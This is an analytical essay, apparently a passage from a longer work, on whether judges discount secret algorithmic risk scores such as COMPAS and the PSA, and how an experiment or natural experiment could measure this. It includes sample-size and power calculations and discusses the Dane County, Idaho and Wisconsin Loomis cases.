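The judges in these studies were explaining their own behavior, and people are often wrong about what influenced them, as in the dice experiment. Later research by Green and Chen, reported in Government Technology, suggests that risk scores can change decision-makers' priorities without their noticing. A judge who sees a score might start to care more about preventing a new arrest and less about keeping the defendant employed. If asked later, the judge could honestly say that public safety was the deciding factor and the score played no part.

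Judges also have a motive to play down their reliance on scores, since independence is central to how they see their job. One Pennsylvania judge told Pruss within ten seconds that they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Nine of the 15 said, unprompted, that judges don't like being told what to do, but did not think this applied to themselves. Seven thought their own sentencing was better than other judges'. Judges who see themselves this way are unlikely to report that they changed a sentence because of a risk score.

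In court, judges may exaggerate how much they rely on scores. Most of the pretrial hearings that Esthappan observed began with a statement that the judge's decisions were "guided by a statistically validated risk assessment". A judge who said this might use the score in the same way as one who told a researcher "I make my own decisions".

Surveys give a different impression from the Pennsylvania interviews. In a national survey by DeMichele and colleagues, which Esthappan summarizes, 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial risk scores, and 79% said their decisions were always or often consistent with the recommendations. If the same judges answered both questions, at least 16% usually decided in line with the recommendations without usually agreeing with the scores, by their own account. Some of them may have followed scores they doubted, but others may have reached the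 same decisions for their own reasons, so these figures measure agreement rather than reliance.

A judge could also complain about secrecy to justify a decision made for other reasons, such as fear of bad headlines, because being unable to check the formula sounds more respectable. Schwarting and Ulbricht point out that written legal reasons are meant to present a decision as correct, and need not describe how the judge reached it. The reasons in a transcript may therefore be legally accurate without revealing why the judge set the score aside.

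A judge who complains about secrecy only when disagreeing with the score may still be sincere, since an untraceable score deserves more trust when it is close to the judge's own estimate. A fairer test of whether the complaint is a pretext is to compare scores that are equally far from that estimate. If the judge puts the risk at 50%, a secret score of 20% deserves about as much doubt as a secret score of 80%, unless the judge suspects the maker of favoring one side. A judge who objects to the secrecy only when the score is 20% probably has some other reason to want the defendant detained.

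### The same instrument, cited in one case and dropped in the next

Esthappan found that judges cited scores that helped them defend a decision and dismissed scores that didn't. Judges who disagreed with a score often began a sentence with "despite" the score, then briefly assessed the case. Undark's *A Calculating Look at Criminal Justice* (2018) quotes Margaret Dooley-Sammuli of the American Civil Liberties Union, who said judges rely on the programs only "when they like the answer". This is a critic's opinion, but it fits what Esthappan observed.

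Both views have trouble explaining why a judge treats the score differently from one defendant to another. If a judge discounts a score because its formula is secret, the judge should not treat it as authoritative in the next hearing, when the formula is still secret. If judges rely on scores regardless of their source, they should not dismiss inconvenient ones so easily. The moderate versions of the two views can still describe a judge's average behavior, but neither explains this variation.

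A judge can also cite a score without relying on it. Suppose the score matches what a judge would have decided anyway in 70 of 100 hearings. The judge cites it in those 70 and sets it aside in the other 30. Agreement is 70% and reliance is zero, although the judge mentions the score in every hearing. A second judge does the same, except in 10 of the other 30 hearings, where the judge has no time to read the file and follows the score. Agreement is now 80% and reliance is 10 percentage points, but an observer in the courtroom would have trouble telling the two judges apart.

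Judges sometimes rely on a score because they can cite it. Judge Hall told Esthappan that he occasionally used a favorable score to justify a decision that a victim opposed. If he would otherwise have given in to the victim, the score changed the outcome, even if it didn't change his view of the defendant. Esthappan concludes that judges mainly use scores to justify harsh decisions, but Hall described using them to justify lenient ones. Esthappan also acknowledges that the study did not systematically measure outcomes.

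Judges have an incentive to be harsh, because they seldom face criticism for detaining someone with a low score. That would lead them to override low scores more freely than high ones. But this incentive can't fully explain the overrides, since the judge in Dane County was usually more lenient when departing from the PSA.

Judges may also read the same score differently depending on the defendant's race. The Intercept (2020) describes a Kentucky study in which judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. Megan Stevenson, the economist who co-wrote the Virginia study, told the outlet that for white defendants "moderate risk was interpreted as low risk", while for Black defendants judges took the same score as a sign of higher risk. Hell Gate's *NYC Judges Have a Tool to Help Them Rule on Pretrial Detention* reports that a study by the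 Data Collaborative for Justice found that New York City judges were more likely to ignore a recommendation for release when the defendant was Black.

An instrument is as traceable for a Black defendant as for a white one. If a judge gives the same score less weight for one of them, secrecy alone can't be the reason. The judge may know of other differences between the two cases, or may be biased. Untraceable scores could still widen such differences, because a vague label such as "moderate" leaves more room for interpretation when the judge can't look up how often people with that label are rearrested.

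## A study that would decide between the two views

An experiment could show how much of a judge's doubt about a risk score comes from not knowing its origin, which interviews and court records can't. Researchers would show sitting judges the same defendants with the same scores, but tell only some of the judges who made the instrument, which factors it uses, how it weighs them and how well it did in tests.

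### What the judges would see

Each judge reads eight realistic bail files, with the charge, the police account, the criminal record and what the lawyers said about the defendant's job and family. For each file, the judge estimates the defendant's risk and chooses release or detention.

The study would randomly assign each case file a high or low risk score and, independently, a report that either describes the instrument or doesn't. A separate group of judges would see no scores. The defendants have to appear to be of moderate risk, because judges wouldn't believe a very low score for someone who had missed six hearings.

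The quantity of interest is a difference between two differences:

discount = (detention rate with a high score − detention rate with a low score, origin given) − (the same difference, origin withheld)

In an invented example, judges who know a score's origin detain 60% of defendants with high scores and 40% of those with low scores. Judges who don't know it detain 55% and 45%. A high score therefore raises detention by 20 percentage points in the first group and 10 in the second, so the discount is 10 points. If reading about the instrument made judges more cautious, detention would rise equally for high and low scores, and the subtraction would remove the increase.

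The no-score group shows whether high or low scores produce the effect. Judges who suspect the score's maker of rating everyone high should discount only high scores.

The description could come from a real published instrument with its name removed, so that everything in it is true. An unfamiliar instrument is better than the PSA. Yacoby and colleagues suggest that their judges may have been confused about how to use explanations because they had previously used the PSA without explanations. Judges who get no description should read a neutral text of the same length, such as instructions for reading the scale.

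Some judges could instead read a plain statement that the maker keeps the method secret. If they discounted the score while judges who read the neutral text did not, the missing information would matter to judges only once someone pointed it out.

### What the four patterns predict

The table extends the running example, in which the judge starts at 30% and a high score corresponds to 70%. A low score here corresponds to 10%. Each entry is the judge's risk estimate after a high score minus the estimate after a low score, in percentage points.

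| Pattern | Origin given | Origin withheld | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight to any score | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Less weight to untraceable scores | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Equal weight | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| More weight to untraceable scores | 30 | 42 | −12 |

If the strong form of the discounting view is right, traceable scores will have an effect of 30, untraceable scores will have an effect of 0, and the discount will be 30. A discount of zero could mean that judges ignore all scores or that they trust all scores equally, so the researchers have to report both effects as well as the difference.

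Test results complicate the comparison because they can raise or lower judges' trust in an instrument. Suppose judges think an unfamiliar instrument has a 60% chance of being sound, and researchers show them results indicating that 60% of instruments are sound and the rest are worthless. If judges give a score a weight of 0.5 when the instrument is sound and zero when it is worthless, the average weight on a documented score would be 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, the same as on an undocumented one. The measured discount would be zero even if every judge followed the updating rule. The study should therefore describe one instrument of ordinary accuracy and report the discount relative to that instrument.

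### Which missing fact matters

A larger version of the study could separately include or omit four facts about the risk score: its maker, its inputs, its weights and its test results. If researchers randomly choose which facts each judge sees, they can estimate the effect of every fact from the same set of judges' decisions.

If judges care mainly about accuracy, adding the test results should increase the score's effect, while adding the weights should make little difference. Courts could then require makers to publish accuracy figures and let them keep their formulas secret. If the weights matter most, trade secrecy is the obstacle to judges relying on the scores. Naming the maker could increase or reduce the score's effect, since judges might trust a state commission more than an unnamed source and a private company less.

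A list of weights also reveals the inputs, so there are 12 possible descriptions rather than 16. If a third of the judges see neither inputs nor weights, a third see only the inputs, and a third see both, the effect of the weights is estimated by comparing the last two groups. That comparison uses two-thirds of the judges, so the study would need 50% more judges to estimate the effect as precisely as a comparison that used all of them.

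### How many decisions the study needs

By convention, researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. With a two-sided test, the true effect must then be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero.

If judges detain about half of the defendants, a single decision has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With *n* decisions in each group, the difference between two groups has a variance of 0.5/*n*. To detect a 10-point effect of the score:

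n = 2.8² × 0.5 / 0.10² = 392 per group, or 784 decisions in two groups

The discount involves four groups, so its variance is 4 × 0.25/*n*, or 1/*n*. To detect a discount of 10 points:

n = 2.8² × 1 / 0.10² = 784 per group, or 3,136 decisions in four groups

If each judge decides eight cases, the study needs 392 judges. A no-score group of the same size would add 784 decisions and 98 judges. To detect a 5-point discount, the study would need four times as many decisions, or 1,568 judges, even without the no-score group.

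The final results from Dane County help show whether a 10-point discount is realistic. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report that 45% of defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity received a signature bond when the PSA was available, compared with 58% when it was not. If a low score raised the signature bond rate by the same 13 points, the difference between the effects of a high and a low score would be 26 points. If judges gave an untraceable score 60% of that weight, the discount would be about 10 points. The trial's interim figures suggest that low scores changed decisions less than high scores did, so a 10-point discount may be optimistic.

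Experiments on transparency can be far smaller than this. *Influence of the algorithm's reliability and transparency in the user's decision-making process* (2023) varied both features among 61 people, with 15 or 16 in each group. They rated the algorithm 4.7 out of 7 when its transparency was low and 4.5 when it was high, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If each participant had made one yes-or-no decision, a study of that size could have reliably detected only a discount of about 72 percentage points or more.

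A study needs far fewer judges if it measures their risk estimates instead of their decisions. If estimates for the same file have a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented figure), about 350 estimates would be enough to detect the 12-point discount in the table, and 44 judges could provide them. But the warnings in Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment changed estimates without changing bail decisions, so a study of estimates alone might not show whether the discount affects defendants.

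Even with 392 judges, the study could not prove that judges weigh both kinds of score equally. The margin of error on the discount would be about 7 points in either direction, so an estimate of zero would rule out only discounts larger than that.

### Eight decisions by the same judge

Eight decisions by one judge are usually less informative than single decisions by eight judges, because a strict judge may detain nearly everyone. The figure of 392 judges was calculated as if the two were equally informative. Suppose differences in strictness account for a tenth of the variation in decisions, so that any two decisions by the same judge have a correlation of 0.1. The number of judges needed then depends on which files each judge sees.

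| What each judge sees | Judges needed |
|---|---|
| Only one combination, such as high scores with the origin withheld | 667 |
| High and low scores, with and without the description | 353 |
| High and low scores, always with the same description or always without one | 478 |

The first arrangement multiplies the required sample by 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.7, because the researchers can't tell a strict judge from one who is reacting to high scores. In the other two, each judge sees as many high scores as low ones, so differences in strictness cancel out. Removing the tenth of the variation they cause reduces the required sample from 392 to 353.

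The sample of 478 also allows for some judges following scores and others ignoring them. It assumes that the effect of a high rather than a low score varies between judges with a standard deviation of 20 points. When each judge sees only one kind of report, chance may put more of the responsive judges in one group. Allowing for this raises the variance of each judge's measured effect from 0.1125 to 0.1525 and the required sample from 353 to 478.

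The last arrangement is the best, despite the extra cost. A judge who has read about the instrument in one file can't forget it in the next. A judge might also notice that a file lacks the description only because the experiment included it in other files.

### How earlier cases affect later ones

Earlier scores may also change how a judge responds to later ones, as may have happened in Dane County. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, by Raji and Liu, works out how much this spillover between cases can distort an experiment's results.

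Suppose judges who rarely see a risk score follow it 20% of the time when they disagree with it, and judges who see one in every case do so 60% of the time. If following every recommendation would raise the detention rate by 20 points, the score raises it by 12 points for judges who always see one. In a trial that shows the score in half of each judge's cases, judges would follow it 40% of the time, and the measured effect would be only 8 points.

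If judges instead grow less responsive after seeing many high-risk results, a trial that shows scores in only half the cases will overstate the scores' effect under full adoption. Raji and Liu also used the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond more to scores the more often they see them. Changing how often each judge saw a score altered the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women but had little impact for white men.

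Raji and Liu recommend randomizing by judge as well as by case. In the proposed experiment, each judge would therefore see a score in all eight files or in none. The researchers could also analyze each judge's first decision separately, because no earlier file could have affected it. With 392 judges, though, that analysis could detect only a discount of about 28 points or more.

Imai and his colleagues tested the Dane County data for spillovers and found no clear sign of them. Raji and Liu object that the test reshuffled the order of the cases but kept the share of cases with a score at one half, so it could not detect an effect of that share.

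A later change in Dane County offers a way to check whether greater exposure to the PSA makes judges more responsive to it. On January 3, 2020, staff began printing PSA reports for all eligible defendants in custody, as Clark-Bernhardt (2019) had announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. If exposure has this effect, decisions should have followed the PSA more closely after that date than in the half of the trial's cases that had a printout. But the pandemic disrupted the courts about ten weeks later, which leaves little time for a clean comparison.

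### True scores in real hearings

Researchers can't give judges false scores in live cases. A false score could lead a judge to jail someone who would otherwise have gone home, or to free someone who then hurts another person. Defendants also have a right to be sentenced on accurate information. In the Dane County trial, which Harvard's ethics board approved, judges saw the true score or none.

Courts sometimes receive wrong scores by accident, and once the error is discovered, researchers could study the decisions judges made with those scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) looks at decisions people made when an algorithm gave them erroneous scores. Such an accident could show how much judges rely on a score, but it would not vary what they know about its origin.

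A live trial could instead randomize what information judges see alongside a defendant's real score. Some judges would receive the usual report, and others would receive the same report with a page explaining who made the tool, what inputs and weights it uses, and how it was tested. No judge would have less information than they do now.

Defendants with high scores have worse records than those with low scores, so the difference in their detention rates does not measure the effect of the score. But chance determines which judges get the extra page, so both groups of judges should see similar defendants. If the difference in detention rates is larger among judges who get the page, the page has probably made them give the score more weight.

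The main threat is again spillover, because judges remember the page and may show it to colleagues. Randomizing whole courthouses would reduce this, but a handful of courthouses could easily differ by chance. Lawyers might also read the page and argue about it, and the result would then include their influence. Nobody appears to have published a trial of this kind.

### Courts that replace or open an instrument

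Researchers could also study courts that replaced a secret instrument with a published one and see whether decisions then followed the scores more closely. The main problem is that the factors, the release recommendations and the training often change at the same time, which makes the effect of publication hard to isolate. Courts may also replace an instrument because their judges already dislike it.

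Suitable courts are hard to find. Mapping Pretrial Injustice, a website that tracks these instruments, reports that at least ten jurisdictions switched to the PSA after February 2020. The replaced instruments it names include a local one from Santa Clara and two widely used ones, but not COMPAS.

A better comparison would keep the instrument the same and change only what its maker discloses. The PSA may be such a case. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation once required local officials to keep details of it confidential, and the foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) printed the factors and weights. But the Benton Institute's *When the Government Rules by Software, Citizens are Left in the Dark* reports that San Francisco's contract still contained a gag clause after the foundation dropped the requirement.

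The main threat to this comparison is that judges may not have read what the foundation published. *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (2020) also argues that the step from the PSA's raw scores to its recommendations is not transparent. A study that treated the PSA as fully traceable from 2016 could therefore find no change even if judges discount scores they can't trace.

The Idaho Legislature's *H0118* (2019) opens the documents and data behind pretrial risk instruments to public inspection, lets defendants review the calculation of their own scores, and bars the instruments' makers from using trade secrecy to block disclosure. According to EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019), it was the first state law of its kind and took effect on July 1, 2019. Researchers could compare Idaho with its neighbors before and after that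 date, but only if some Idaho courts had used a secret instrument and kept using it after its maker had to disclose how it worked.

The Idaho Supreme Court later required its approval for any pretrial instrument that courts consider from January 1, 2025, and approved only the PSA and the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment (*In Re: Approval of Pre-Trial Risk Assessment Tools*, 2024). A court that had to switch did so because of this order, not because its judges disliked the old instrument. But the switch would also have changed the factors and recommendations, not just the secrecy.

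A study in Wisconsin could compare how the same judges use a secret instrument, COMPAS, and a published one, the PSA. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections uses COMPAS from arrest to discharge, and Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Implementing the PSA* lists the year each county adopted the PSA. La Crosse County, where Judge Horne sentenced Loomis, adopted it in 2019. A judge there could see the PSA at a bail hearing and COMPAS at sentencing. Comparing the two would hold the judge constant, but bail and sentencing are such different decisions that secrecy could explain only part of any difference in how much the judge relied on each score.

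### Wisconsin before and after the warnings

The 2016 Loomis ruling allows another comparison, because it required warnings in Wisconsin but not in other places that use COMPAS. Researchers would measure how much longer sentences are for defendants with high scores than for defendants with similar records and low scores, then check whether that gap shrank more in Wisconsin than elsewhere after the ruling. This is a version of the difference-in-differences method that Stevenson and Doleac used in Virginia. ProPublica wrote at the time that the effect on judges was unclear, and no before-and-after study appears to have been published since.

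The main threat to the study is ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, published on May 23, 2016, about seven weeks before the Loomis ruling. The Wisconsin Supreme Court cited it in that ruling, and judges everywhere could have read it. If it affected all judges equally, comparing Wisconsin with other places removes its effect. But Wisconsin's judges may have paid more attention because the article described Zilly's sentencing in their state. The estimate of the ruling's effect would then include some of the article's effect too.

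The ruling also restricted how judges may use COMPAS, so a judge who stops citing the score as a reason for prison may be obeying the court while still believing the score. Researchers could therefore study the conditions of supervision, which judges are still allowed to base partly on COMPAS. If high scores came to have less effect on those conditions too, the restriction on prison sentences would be an unlikely explanation. Secrecy might still not be the reason, because the five warnings were introduced together and judges could be reacting to one of the others.
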